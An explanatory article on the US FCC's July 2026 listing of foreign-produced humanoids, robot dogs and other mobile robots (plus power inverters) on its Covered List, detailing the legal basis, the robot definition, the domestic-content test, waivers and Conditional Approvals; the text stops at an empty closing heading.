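# The US import ban on Chinese and other foreign-made humanoid robots and robot dogs

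## What the United States banned, and when

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the US market. The FCC regulates US radio, telephone and internet communications, and most electronic devices need its approval, called an equipment authorization, before anyone may import, market or sell them in the country. The best-known mobile robots are humanoids, which have a roughly human body, usually with two arms and two legs, and quadrupeds, four-legged machines commonly called robot dogs. The two largest humanoid makers, AGIBOT and Unitree, are Chinese, and Unitree also makes robot dogs. The main US makers are Tesla, Figure, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics.

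In a public notice, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" and "foreign-produced power inverters" to its Covered List, which names equipment and services that the US government has judged an unacceptable national security risk. Listed equipment cannot get a new authorization. The only exception for a foreign-produced robot is a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, as the US government now calls the Department of Defense.

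In the retelling this easily becomes an August ban on Chinese robots. Each part of that phrase needs correcting.

The ban on robots took effect in July, on the day of the notice, with no grace period. Much of the coverage came in August, while law firms were publishing their analyses and the FCC was revising the inverter entry. The law firm Sidley, in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), warns its clients that a robot in inventory on 28 July but not yet authorized counts as a new model.

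The ban applies to robots made in any foreign country, not only China. The entry names no country, and the FCC (2026) described the listed products in its accompanying fact sheet as a risk "regardless of the nationality of origin". A humanoid built in Germany or South Korea is therefore treated the same as one built in Hangzhou, even if a US company built it. China is still the evident target. *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites an estimate that Chinese firms hold roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids. But the government did not follow the narrower model of the Department of Commerce's rule on connected vehicles, although the robot definition borrows from it. That rule applies only where there is a link to China or Russia, and it phases in by model year, from 2027 for software and 2030 for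 connectivity hardware. Sidley has advised companies that robots will not get the same treatment.

The ban applies only to new models. Dealers may still import and sell any model that the FCC authorized before 28 July, and owners may keep using the robots they have. The ban also does not affect sales to federal agencies. Ford (2026), in *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*, opened by reporting that the administration had banned the import of humanoids and quadrupeds manufactured outside the United States. Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026) was more exact, describing a block on new models. The term "import ban" is therefore accurate only for foreign models that the FCC has not yet authorized.

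### How a communications regulator can stop an import

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio spectrum, can decide whether a robot dog may enter the country because in 2021 Congress joined two bodies of law that had developed separately.

The older of them concerns interference. Any device that emits radio-frequency energy can disturb other devices, and the Communications Act allows the FCC to regulate this "interference potential". The FCC therefore requires an authorization before import or marketing, and says the requirement covers almost all electrical and electronic products. The Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, describes two routes to approval. Devices that transmit on purpose, such as phones and anything with Bluetooth, need certification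 from a Telecommunications Certification Body, which reviews the test data and approves or refuses the application. Devices without a transmitter, such as microwave ovens or LED bulbs, need only a declaration by the manufacturer or importer that they meet the technical standards. A robot that communicates over Wi-Fi or a cellular network needs certification. For most of the system's history, approval depended on whether a product would disturb radio reception and did not take espionage into account.

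Congress created the Covered List in the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, which became law in March 2020, when Washington's concern was Chinese equipment in American telephone networks. The Act itself barred carriers from spending FCC subsidies on listed equipment, and a reimbursement program helped those with 10 million or fewer customers remove what they had already installed. The Act did not stop anyone from importing listed products or selling them in shops.

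The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 directed the FCC to adopt rules under which it would "no longer review or approve" authorization applications for equipment on the Covered List. The FCC released those rules on 25 November 2022. Since then, listed products have been ineligible for authorization, and nobody may legally import, market or sell them without it. Every applicant must also certify that its product is not on the list. The robot ban therefore required a new entry on the Covered List but no new statute.

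The ban covers only new models because it applies when a company seeks FCC authorization, so products already authorized are unaffected. Since 2022, the FCC has asserted that it may also revoke older authorizations. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has taken or proposed such steps against some listed equipment, including Huawei's. The FCC took no such steps against robots on 28 July.

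### Who decides what goes on the list

The FCC keeps the Covered List but does not choose what goes on it. Under section 2 of the 2019 Act, it must list a piece of equipment "if and only if" two conditions hold.

One condition is a finding, by somebody other than the FCC, that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The finding can come from four places:

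- an executive branch interagency body with national security expertise
- the Department of Commerce, acting under a 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain
- Congress itself, through the restrictions on Chinese telecommunications equipment in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019
- an appropriate national security agency

The other condition is that the equipment must be able to route or inspect users' data, remotely disrupt a communications network, or otherwise pose an unacceptable risk. The last of these is broad enough to cover a machine that doesn't carry anyone's network traffic.

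The FCC must act on any qualifying finding it receives. If a finding is the only basis for an entry and the body that made it reverses it, the FCC must remove the entry. The FCC has read the Act this way since 2020, and it wrote in its July fact sheet that it "cannot update this list on its own". The timing of the listings fits this reading. An interagency body convened by the White House sent its finding on robots, called a National Security Determination, on 27 July, and the listing followed the next day. The drone determination of 21 December 2025 led to a listing on 22 December, and the router determination of Friday 20 March 2026 led to one the following Monday. The FCC could not have weighed the merits of an entire product category in that time, and the Act does not require it to.

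The FCC's claim that it had no choice is a fair reading of the law, although Congress framed the first condition around equipment "produced or provided by any entity", wording that suits an entry for Huawei better than one for every robot built outside the United States. The FCC did not argue this point in its July notice. It found that the determination met the terms of section 2 and concluded that it had to list the equipment. The reasons for the ban are therefore the interagency body's, and a critic of the ban has to address that body's determination. Wiley points out that the government has not named the agencies that sat on the body. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed the result and described his agency as acting "in lock step" with the security agencies.

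### From naming companies to naming places

The robot entry is one of the later examples of a change in how the government uses the list. The dates below come from the FCC's table.

| Date of listing | Equipment or services | Identified by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2021 | Telecommunications and video surveillance equipment of Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua (for the last three, only in security-related uses) | Company |
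| 25 March 2022 | Kaspersky security products; services of China Mobile and China Telecom | Company |
| 20 September 2022 | Services of Pacific Networks and China Unicom | Company |
| 23 July 2024 | Kaspersky antivirus software | Company |
| 22 December 2025 | Foreign-produced drones and their critical components | Place of production |
| 23 March 2026 | Foreign-produced consumer-grade routers | Place of production |
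| 7 July 2026 | International services of Digitalsystem Technology | Company |
| 28 July 2026 | Foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices | Place of production |

The FCC (2021) named five Chinese manufacturers in its first list. For more than four years, every addition also named individual companies, and the list grew to nine Chinese companies and one Russian company, Kaspersky.

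Drones were the first whole category of equipment that the FCC listed. Its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) added every foreign-produced drone, along with foreign-produced motors, batteries, flight controllers and other critical parts. The same notice also used the older method, adding specific equipment that Congress had singled out in a defense act. Three months later the FCC (2026) added foreign-produced home routers, citing among other things their part in the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon cyberattacks on US infrastructure. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Adds Routers Produced in a Foreign Country to Its Covered List* (2026) described a "new industry-based approach", and by Sidley's count robots and inverters were the third and fourth listings of whole categories in eight months. The FCC still lists companies by name as well,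 as it did with Digitalsystem Technology three weeks before it listed robots.

A company listing covers the named firm and its subsidiaries, but unlisted competitors can still sell the same kind of product, even from the same city. A listing by place of production covers startups that do not yet exist, if they build their robots abroad, as well as manufacturers in allied countries that nobody has accused of anything.

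The newer method is milder in one respect. A company named on the list cannot use self-declaration even for products the list does not cover, and it faces extra filing duties and limits on its dealings with some businesses that the FCC regulates. The FCC stated in the July notice that none of this applies to makers of robots or inverters, because it identifies the equipment "by place of production, not by entity". Unitree cannot get a new foreign-built humanoid authorized, but the robot entry does not subject it to the additional restrictions that Huawei faces as a named company.

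### The inverter entry and its revision

The notice also covers power inverters, which convert the direct current from a source such as a solar panel or battery into the alternating current that the grid and household appliances use. The interagency body was concerned about inverters with a remote connection, which a foreign firm might use to switch them off or collect data. The July definition was very broad, covering connected devices that convert current in either direction, whether in a home solar system or a data center's backup power supply.

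It lasted 23 days. On 19 August the Department of War sent a second determination, and on 20 August the FCC (2026) rewrote the definition to match:

- The entry now covers only inverters that work in parallel with the utility grid, on the reasoning that a fault in any other kind stays local.
- A wired connection such as Ethernet counts as well as a wireless one, and so does the mere capacity to accept a connecting component.
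- Inverters that qualify for a federal tax credit for domestic manufacturing no longer count as foreign-produced.

That revision came quickly, which is a reason not to treat any of these entries as settled. The FCC had already amended the December 2025 drone entry four times by late July, and toy drones are among the products now exempt. For robots, the August update left the definition unchanged and revised only the FCC's published guidance on how to read it, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

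On 16 August 2026, four days before that update, the US robot company Foundation announced that it had shown officials of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a humanoid that could patrol the southern border. This was a separate event, though the same news coverage may mention both.

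## Which robots the rule covers

In its July fact sheet, the FCC described advanced robotic devices as "mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds". The binding definition, which the FCC adopted unchanged from the National Security Determination, is much wider. It does not require legs, arms or any resemblance to a living thing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, concluded in *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* that the definition covers practically every mobile robot with a network connection.

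The ban applies only to a machine that is both an "advanced robotic device" and "foreign-produced". What a machine can do and what it contains determine whether it is an advanced robotic device. Whether it is foreign-produced depends on where the maker built it and, in most readings, on what its parts cost.

### The definition, condition by condition

The law firm Steptoe reproduces the definition almost word for word. It begins with a "mechanical mobile device" and adds four conditions, all of which must hold:

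- The device can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting its ground station or docking station if it has one.
- It contains a sensor that can perceive its surroundings, a component that can provide a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second (kbps) in either direction, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

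The movement condition is easy to meet because wheels and tracks count as well as legs. The distance condition sets no minimum and treats remote control and autonomy alike, so a robot that someone steers with a joystick from the next room meets it, as does one that navigates a building on its own.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) that including the dock's weight brings in some machines that would otherwise be too light. The firm also considers the 200 kbps minimum low enough to cover a wide range of connected products. Ordinary home Wi-Fi is at least a hundred times faster. Wired connections count too, so a maker cannot avoid the rule by replacing the antenna with an Ethernet socket.

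The software may run "either locally or remotely". The wording is odd, because a robot doesn't contain a program that runs on a remote server, but the purpose is clear enough. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), warns that moving a robot's control or perception into the cloud does not necessarily take it outside the ban. The definition also lists firmware and the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

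Model weights are only one kind of software that can help a machine meet the definition, although Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* describes them as covered software. The FCC has not put any AI model on the Covered List by mentioning them. As Sidley observes, coverage depends entirely on the origin of the hardware. A Chinese-built robot running an American model is covered, and a robot that passes the domestic production test is not, even if its model comes from China.

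### What the definition leaves out

The determination excludes six kinds of machine, whatever their country of origin:

- connected vehicles, as the Department of Commerce defines them, but of any weight
- vehicles that operate only on a rail line
- drones, which already have their own entry on the Covered List
- underwater vehicles that can operate without a person aboard
- medical devices under federal food and drug law, including surgical robots, artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs
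- fixed, stationary robots for industrial or medical use, such as factory arms and gantries

The vehicle exclusion covers only vehicles manufactured primarily for public streets, roads and highways, according to the Commerce definition given in *FCC Covered List Expands to include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Kerai, 2026), a guide from the testing company Nemko. A warehouse forklift does not meet this definition. A sidewalk delivery robot probably does not either, and both Sidley and the law firm Cooley (2026) treat delivery robots as covered.

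The robot ban's exclusion for road vehicles has no weight limit, while Commerce's own rule covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, so neither the rule nor the robot ban covers a heavy autonomous truck. Sidley notes that Commerce has said it intends to deal with commercial vehicles separately. Excluded machines may still face other restrictions, and drones are the clearest example.

### Five machines put to the test

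The table applies the definition to five machines, assuming that each is foreign-produced and needs a new authorization.

| Machine | Moves on the ground, away from its operator | Over 4.4 lb with dock | Sensor, network link and software | Exclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Covered |
| Robot vacuum with dock | Yes | Usually | Yes, if it connects to a network | None | Usually covered |
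| Warehouse guided vehicle | Yes | Yes | Usually | None, unless it runs only on rails | Probably covered |
| Fixed factory arm | No | Yes | Often | Fixed industrial robot | Not covered |
| 1.5 kg toy robot without a dock | Yes | No | Possibly | None | Not covered |

The **Unitree G1** is the simplest case. It walks, weighs about 35 kg, senses its surroundings with a depth camera and a laser scanner, and connects over Wi-Fi. Unitree builds it in China, so a new version would need a Conditional Approval.

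The FCC's announcement emphasized walking robots, but the ban also covers some household robots. Schenck (2026), in *The FCC's foreign robot ban declares war on robotic vacuum cleaners*, reported on 29 July that the FCC had clarified that the ban affects vacuums. By 3 August, the FCC had published questions and answers confirming that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are included if they meet the definition, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

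The rule does not cover a robot vacuum with no network connection, whatever its weight. A very light connected vacuum may be covered only because the weight of its dock counts too. For example, a 1.8 kg vacuum with a 0.7 kg charging base comes to 2.5 kg, or about 5.5 pounds. Sidley calls consumer devices "intended targets rather than collateral" because the determination relies partly on a security flaw in household robots.

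**Warehouse guided vehicle.** An automated guided vehicle (AGV) carries goods along a set route, often by following a wire, tape or markers. It has less freedom than an autonomous mobile robot, which plans its own path, so lawyers had some reason to think the rule might not cover it. On 3 August the law firm K&L Gates named a warehouse AGV among the products that "may sit entirely outside the listing".

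However, according to Crowell & Moring, the FCC confirmed in its guidance of 20 August that AGVs may fall within the definition even when they follow predefined paths, because they still operate at a distance from a person on the basis of commands or sensor data. The guidance concerns AGVs that are neither made primarily for public roads nor confined to a rail line. By September, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* listed AGVs among covered machines without qualification.

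That is a slight overstatement, because the FCC used the word "may" and an AGV still has to meet the remaining conditions. A simple cart that follows a buried wire and has no network link would not meet them. But it is no longer safe to assume that a fixed route is enough to keep a vehicle outside the rule.

The rule explicitly excludes factory arms that are bolted to the floor, and they would fail its definition anyway because they do not travel. The Foundation for American Innovation counts the same arm on a mobile base as covered. Morrison Foerster identifies a harder case, a nominally fixed robot that workers can reposition. An arm that a crew unbolts and wheels to another station once a month is still hard to call a mobile device. The status of an arm that workers move several times a day is less certain, and the definition sets no dividing line.

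**Toy robot.** At 1.5 kg (3.3 pounds), the toy is too light to be covered, even if it has a camera, Wi-Fi and software from a Chinese server. Adding a 600-gram dock would bring the total to 2.1 kg and could make it a covered device. The entry doesn't exempt toys, although the FCC's drone entry now does, so calling a 3 kg humanoid a toy would not exempt it.

Some caution is warranted in relying on the FCC's questions and answers. Squire Patton Boggs notes that much of the guidance most favorable to industry appears only there and in the fact sheet, not in the operative documents, which are the public notice and an accompanying waiver. The FCC also revises the page. Its August notice gave 20 August as the date of the latest version, which includes the AGV guidance, so an answer from early August could have been out of date by the end of the month.

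### What "foreign-produced" means

The determination counts an article as "foreign-produced" if it is not a "domestic end product", rather than using the ordinary meaning of "made abroad". "Domestic end product" is a term from the Buy American rules, which restrict what federal agencies may purchase, but the determination uses it to restrict what companies may sell to any buyer. Sidley describes the entry as the first on the Covered List to rely on a trade-law standard.

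The standard appears in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, at *25.101 General* (48 CFR 25.101). It has two requirements for most manufactured goods:

1. The maker must manufacture the article in the United States.
2. The cost of domestic components must exceed 65% of the cost of all components for items delivered from 2024 through 2028, and 75% for items delivered from 2029.

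The regulation sets the required domestic share for 2029 at 75%. The FCC used the same figure in its August notice, when it wrote out the same standard for inverters, and Sidley, Steptoe and Crowell & Moring also use it. K&L Gates gives 70% and attributes it to the FCC's questions and answers. A robot with a domestic share of 72% would fail in 2029, though it would pass if the threshold were 70%.

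Neither the place of design nor the company's nationality affects the calculation. A Chinese or German firm could in principle make a robot that counts as domestic by manufacturing it in the United States with enough American parts. The earlier router entry was stricter because it counted a router as foreign if any major stage of production, including design and development, took place abroad.

A robot that passes is not covered. Its maker needs no exemption from the Department of War, and its status does not expire, whereas the comparable exemption for drones lapses on 1 January 2028. The robot still needs ordinary FCC authorization, and other FCC rules may block it. K&L Gates describes an order of 22 July 2026 that will bar new devices containing logic-bearing hardware (parts that process instructions or data) from companies named on the Covered List.

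### The calculation, with an example

If a company builds a humanoid in Ohio with components costing $40,000, domestic components must account for more than $26,000 of that total through 2028 and more than $30,000 from 2029.

| Domestic components | Domestic share | Through 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | 60% | Foreign-produced | Foreign-produced |
| $27,000 | 67.5% | Domestic | Foreign-produced |
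| $31,000 | 77.5% | Domestic | Domestic |

With $24,000 of American parts, the robot counts as foreign-produced even though the company's own workers built it in Ohio. With $27,000, it passes for now, but for it to pass in 2029, the company would have to shift more than $3,000 of spending from foreign to domestic parts. If the company moved final assembly to Mexico, the robot would fail in every row because it would no longer be manufactured in the United States.

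The denominator is the cost of the robot's components, not the robot's price, so selling the Ohio robot for $90,000 would not change the result. Some legal summaries are imprecise about this. K&L Gates refers to the device's total value, and Morrison Foerster refers to the cost of the finished product.

Tariffs, however, can bring a domestic manufacturer's robot under the ban, even when they are meant to encourage domestic production. For components that a manufacturer buys, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) counts the purchase price, the cost of transport to the factory and any applicable duty. If the government imposes a new 25% duty on the foreign parts of the robot with $27,000 of domestic parts and $13,000 of foreign ones, the counted cost of the foreign parts rises to $16,250 and the total to $43,250. The domestic share falls to 62.4%, so the robot no longer passes, even though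 its parts are the same.

Parts from allied countries don't count as American under the FCC's test. The Department of War uses a looser test for its own purchases, set out in *225.101 General* (2026), part of the defense supplement to the purchasing rules (DFARS). It adds components from "qualifying" countries, which have procurement agreements with the United States, to the American total. For example, a US-built robot with $20,000 of American parts, $8,000 of German parts and $12,000 of Chinese parts has a 70% share under the defense test, which is enough, but only 50% under the FCC's. The department could therefore count the robot as domestic even though the FCC must treat it as foreign.

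A foreign motor or battery sold on its own is not covered, because the robot entry does not list components separately. In a finished robot, the part's cost counts against the maker. According to Morgan Lewis, a company that does not know where a part comes from must generally treat it as foreign, and a part's origin under the rule may differ from the country of origin the company declares to customs. Many firms must now collect origin records for the FCC for the first time, because an applicant's certification that a US-built robot is not covered includes a conclusion about component costs. Those costs matter a great deal to US makers because many of them depend on Chinese parts.

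### The off-the-shelf question

The purchasing regulation waives the component-cost test for "acquisitions of COTS items", meaning commercially available off-the-shelf goods sold in substantial quantities on the ordinary market. If the waiver carries over to the FCC's rule, a commercial robot assembled in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts could still count as a domestic end product.

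Law firms describe the cost requirement differently. Morrison Foerster says without qualification that it is waived for off-the-shelf products. Morgan Lewis also mentions the waiver but adds that US manufacture is still relevant. It warns that final assembly in the United States may not be enough for a product that is not off-the-shelf. Sidley and Steptoe explain the cost test without mentioning a waiver. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's questions and answers, writes that a device qualifies "only if" it exceeds the test's percentage.

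The argument for applying the waiver is that the determination refers to the definition in section 25.101(a), the same paragraph that contains the waiver. But the waiver concerns acquisitions, and a company asking for FCC authorization is not selling the government anything. A new model awaiting its first authorization can also hardly have sold in substantial quantities, at least in the United States. When the FCC wrote out the domestic test for inverters in August, it included the cost percentages but no off-the-shelf exception.

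The case against the waiver seems stronger, mainly because the market is made up largely of commercial products, so the cost test would rarely apply if the waiver did. But the FCC wrote those words about inverters, not robots, and a US manufacturer that uses many Chinese parts has a strong incentive to argue that the waiver applies.

A separate rule applies to products made wholly or predominantly of iron or steel. Foreign iron and steel must account for less than 5% of their component cost, and the off-the-shelf waiver generally does not apply. A humanoid is unlikely to fall under this rule because it contains many motors, batteries and processors, but a plain steel warehouse cart might.

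### Other gaps in the text

A footnote to the Covered List seems at first to narrow the ban considerably. In it, the FCC says that each category on the list includes only equipment "capable of the functions" in section 2(b)(2) of the 2019 Act, which is the second of the Act's two conditions for listing. A robot lawn mower might fail this condition by neither handling users' data nor offering a way to disrupt a network.

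However, the footnote also includes that condition's catch-all, and the interagency body has already found that foreign-produced advanced robotic devices pose an unacceptable risk as a class. A manufacturer could argue that its own machine meets no part of the condition, but it would be disputing a finding that the FCC considers binding. The footnote therefore gives manufacturers a possible argument in litigation but little practical protection.

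The network condition is more open to interpretation. To be covered, a robot must contain a component "capable of" 200 kbps, which suggests that a fast radio counts even if the maker has switched it off or limited its speed. The definition does not specify whether to measure a chip's rated speed or its speed in use, and a small robot with a slow Bluetooth link could be above 200 kbps by one measure and below it by the other. The August revision added inverters that can accept a connecting component but made no similar change for robots, so a robot shipped with an empty slot for a network module, and no other connection, appears not to be covered.

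It is also unclear how the rise to 75% will work. Under the purchasing regulation, an item must normally meet the threshold for the year in which the supplier delivers it, even if the government contract spans the change. An FCC authorization, however, covers a model, which a company may sell for years. Neither of the FCC's notices specifies whether units of a robot authorized in 2027 with a 67.5% domestic share would count as foreign-produced if sold in 2029. The model would probably keep its authorization, as foreign models did in July 2026, but a redesigned version would need to meet the higher figure.

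Wiley reports that the FCC has proposed extending the same test from robots and inverters to every Covered List entry where the place of production matters. That would give the agency a reason to answer some of these questions in a formal rule.

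## How foreign robots can still be sold, updated or imported

Foreign robots that the FCC authorized before the ban remain legal to sell, and new models can still enter the country for testing or with the Department of War's permission.

### Models authorized before 28 July 2026

An FCC authorization covers a model, so a company that held one before 28 July may keep building that robot abroad and shipping it to American dealers, and the rule doesn't limit how many. Wiley's *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026) notes that authorizations currently last indefinitely unless the holder withdraws one or the FCC ends it.

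A robot dog made in Hangzhou in 2028 can therefore be imported legally if it is the same model that the FCC authorized in 2025. Morrison Foerster advises that a variant of an authorized robot needs its own authorization, just as a new model does. Unless newer models get exemptions, the foreign robots sold in the United States will fall behind those the same makers sell elsewhere.

The FCC could also withdraw this permission. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025) created a procedure for limiting old authorizations to stop further import or marketing of the models they cover. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the agency has since proposed to stop imports of foreign "military-grade" drones that it had previously approved. In July 2026 it also proposed fixed terms for all authorizations and a faster way to revoke them. It had not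 aimed any such measure at robots when it listed them, but a dealer who plans to sell existing models for years is relying on the agency not to do so.

### Software and firmware updates until 2029

A rule that the FCC adopted on 28 October 2025, nine months before it listed robots, nearly stopped robots already in American homes and warehouses from getting security patches.

Makers can normally alter an authorized device without applying for a new authorization, through what the FCC calls a permissive change. A Class I change does not degrade the characteristics the maker reported at certification and generally requires no filing. A Class II change, as Pillsbury explains, degrades them but keeps the device within the FCC's limits, and the maker must submit test data. Software updates can fall into either class.

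The October 2025 rule closed this procedure to equipment on the Covered List. When the FCC added foreign-produced robots to the list, robots it had authorized years earlier became covered too. That would have barred their makers from issuing even a patch for a known vulnerability, even though the ban rests partly on cybersecurity.

The FCC therefore issued a waiver on the same day as the ban. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates "that mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. The agency counts all updates that keep a robot working, such as security patches and changes for compatibility with a new operating system. The waiver applies only to robots authorized before 28 July. For a Class II change, the maker must still submit test results and wait for the FCC's acknowledgment before marketing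 the modified robot.

The FCC listed foreign drones in December 2025 but did not waive the rule for them until 21 January 2026, and that first waiver covered only Class I changes and ran for less than a year. In May the agency extended it to 2029 and added Class II changes. Robots got this broader, longer waiver immediately. The drone precedent makes another extension seem likely, although the FCC has promised nothing beyond the 2029 date.

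It is less clear whether the waiver covers updates that add abilities. Suppose a maker sends a two-year-old humanoid a new AI model that lets it fold laundry. The update does not obviously mitigate harm, and the robot would have kept working without it. The maker could argue that the update needs no permission because it does not change the radio characteristics that the FCC certifies. The waiver does not settle this question, which matters more for robots than for routers because buyers expect a robot to improve with its software.

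### Why hardware changes remain barred

The waiver does not cover hardware, so the October 2025 prohibition still applies to it. In July 2026 the FCC confirmed that modifying authorized equipment is unlawful once it is on the Covered List.

The FCC did not explain in the waiver why it limited it to software. One likely reason is that a maker could otherwise replace an old robot part by part until it had a new model under the old authorization. The router waivers support this reading. In June 2026 the FCC allowed Sercomm, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to replace discontinued parts such as diodes and crystals, as well as memory chips in short supply. Sercomm had told the agency that the changes would not improve the routers' performance, and that it would not sell the altered routers as a distinct model or replace American parts with foreign ones.

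Sercomm's request also shows how the hardware rule can end sales of a model that is still authorized. If a supplier stops making a chip, the robot's maker cannot substitute another without a waiver, and production for the US market must stop when the old chips run out. The FCC's *Arcadyan Technology Corporation Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) gave another router company permission to make such substitutions.

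Intel obtained the first hardware waiver for robots. Its US chip factories use automated guided vehicles to move materials, and the company worried that it could not update them, according to Hess (2026), in *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*. Intel filed its petition on 16 October and the FCC granted it six days later. EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) gives the company's reasons:

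- The vehicles had been in use for more than 20 years.
- Intel had found no proven domestic alternative that met its requirements.
- Replacing the vehicles would take years.

Intel was not sure that the ban covered its vehicles and asked for the waiver as a precaution. The waiver lasts one year and applies only to the vehicles and work that Intel listed. The FCC said it wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of domestic chipmaking services to Intel's customers (Reuters, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*, 2026).

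Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that the FCC will keep considering such requests until it has permanent rules. That is probably right, but Intel could argue that refusal would threaten American chip production. Most applicants, such as a shop that wants a better battery in its imported robot dogs, have a much weaker case.

### Conditional Approval for new models

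To get a Conditional Approval and bring a new model to market, a maker goes through four steps:

1. The maker sends an application to an FCC mailbox.
2. The Department of War evaluates it. For drones, routers and inverters, the Department of Homeland Security may also decide, but not for robots.
3. If the department finds that the robot does not pose an unacceptable risk, it sends the FCC a specific determination, and the FCC must then exempt the robot from the Covered List.
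4. The maker applies for an ordinary equipment authorization.

An approval can cover one robot or a class of robots. Steptoe's example of a class is all the robots made by one manufacturer.

Besides a security assessment, applicants must provide information under three headings in the FCC's guidance document. Compliance Gate's *FCC Bans on Imported Robots* lists these as corporate structure, manufacturing and supply chain disclosure, and a "U.S. Manufacturing and Onshoring Plan". Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* adds that applicants must disclose their investors and may face further questions from officials. The onshoring plan can include investments, hiring, factories and milestones, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026), an article on a consumer review site.

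The exemption legally depends on whether the Department of War decides that a robot poses an unacceptable risk. In practice, the onshoring plan also requires a foreign maker to commit to moving production to the United States, as *Covered List Roundup* confirms. Even a company with a secure robot would have trouble completing the application if it did not intend to build an American factory.

#### Who has received one

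The FCC (2026) announced the first approvals for robots on 9 September 2026, exempting four robotic lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna (the 305v IQ, 310v IQ, 420v IQ and 440v IQ). They were the only robots on the list of approvals at that date, so the list included no humanoids, four-legged robots or robots from Chinese makers.

The same list allows a comparison with the two product categories that the FCC had restricted earlier.

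| Category | Added to Covered List | First approval | Days between | Companies approved by 9 September 2026 | End date of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and drone parts | 22 December 2025 | 17 March 2026 | 85 | 18 | None, on conditions |
| Routers | 23 March 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 22 | 21 | Usually about 18 months after approval |
| Robots | 28 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 43 | 1 | None given |

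The Department of War is willing to grant approvals, sometimes for whole product lines, and Netgear received one for most of its home routers. But the approved companies are mainly American, Taiwanese and European, and DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the world drone market, is not among them. Outsiders also cannot easily learn what an applicant must offer to get approval. When the first drone approvals came out, the FCC had not published details of the applications, according to Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026). The September notice on the mowers gives only the maker and the model names.

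Husqvarna's approvals show that a company can get an exemption. They are weak evidence that Unitree or AGIBOT could get one for a humanoid, because both companies are Chinese and the FCC singled out humanoids when it announced the ban.

#### How long an approval lasts, and when applications close

The mowers' approvals start on 9 September 2026 and have no end date. This looks deliberate, because the same notice sets an end date of 6 March 2028 for two router companies' approvals. Since a determination of 21 July 2026, drone approvals have been valid indefinitely as long as the company keeps to its onshoring plan and the products pass updated vetting. Robots appear to be getting similar treatment, although the FCC has explained open-ended approvals only for drones.

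The terms of an approval can also change later. The first drone approvals were due to expire on 31 December 2026, but the July determination removed that limit. A future determination could presumably restore an expiry date.

The filing deadline is less clear. Taft's *Robotics and Power Equipment Manufacturers Face Expanded FCC National Security Review Requirements* advises makers to prepare their petitions "before the Jan. 1, 2028 filing deadline", and Morgan Lewis gives the same date for submissions. The FCC mentions no deadline in either the July notice or the fact sheet. If that date is right, a foreign maker that develops its first robot in 2028 will be unable to apply for an exemption unless the government extends the deadline. A company planning to sell in the United States would be safer filing before 2028.

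### Importing robots for research and testing

A laboratory that wants an unauthorized foreign robot for its own work may not need an exemption. The FCC's import rules let companies bring in devices without authorization for testing and product development, as long as nobody markets or sells them. The current limit is 4,000 units, though Compliance Gate describes these imports as "small batches".

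The FCC has proposed tightening the allowance, reportedly to 40 units for products listed by place of production, which now include robots. Wiley's July summary mentions only a plan to restrict imports of covered equipment, without giving a figure. The FCC published the plan in the Federal Register as part of wider changes to its rules on importing, marketing and operating devices before authorization.

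A limit of 40 robots would hardly affect a university group that studies how a new robot walks, but it would constrain a company that wanted to collect training data with several hundred. If the FCC authorized a model before the ban, neither needs the allowance for it.

Comments on the proposal were due on 8 September and replies on 21 September, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. The proposal was still pending on 27 October, when *Covered List Roundup* described the permanent rules for existing equipment as unfinished. Those rules could also help owners. The FCC (2026) announced that it was considering allowing some hardware updates, as well as software updates, to installed equipment, which would reduce the need for waivers like Intel's.

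### The July 2026 order on components

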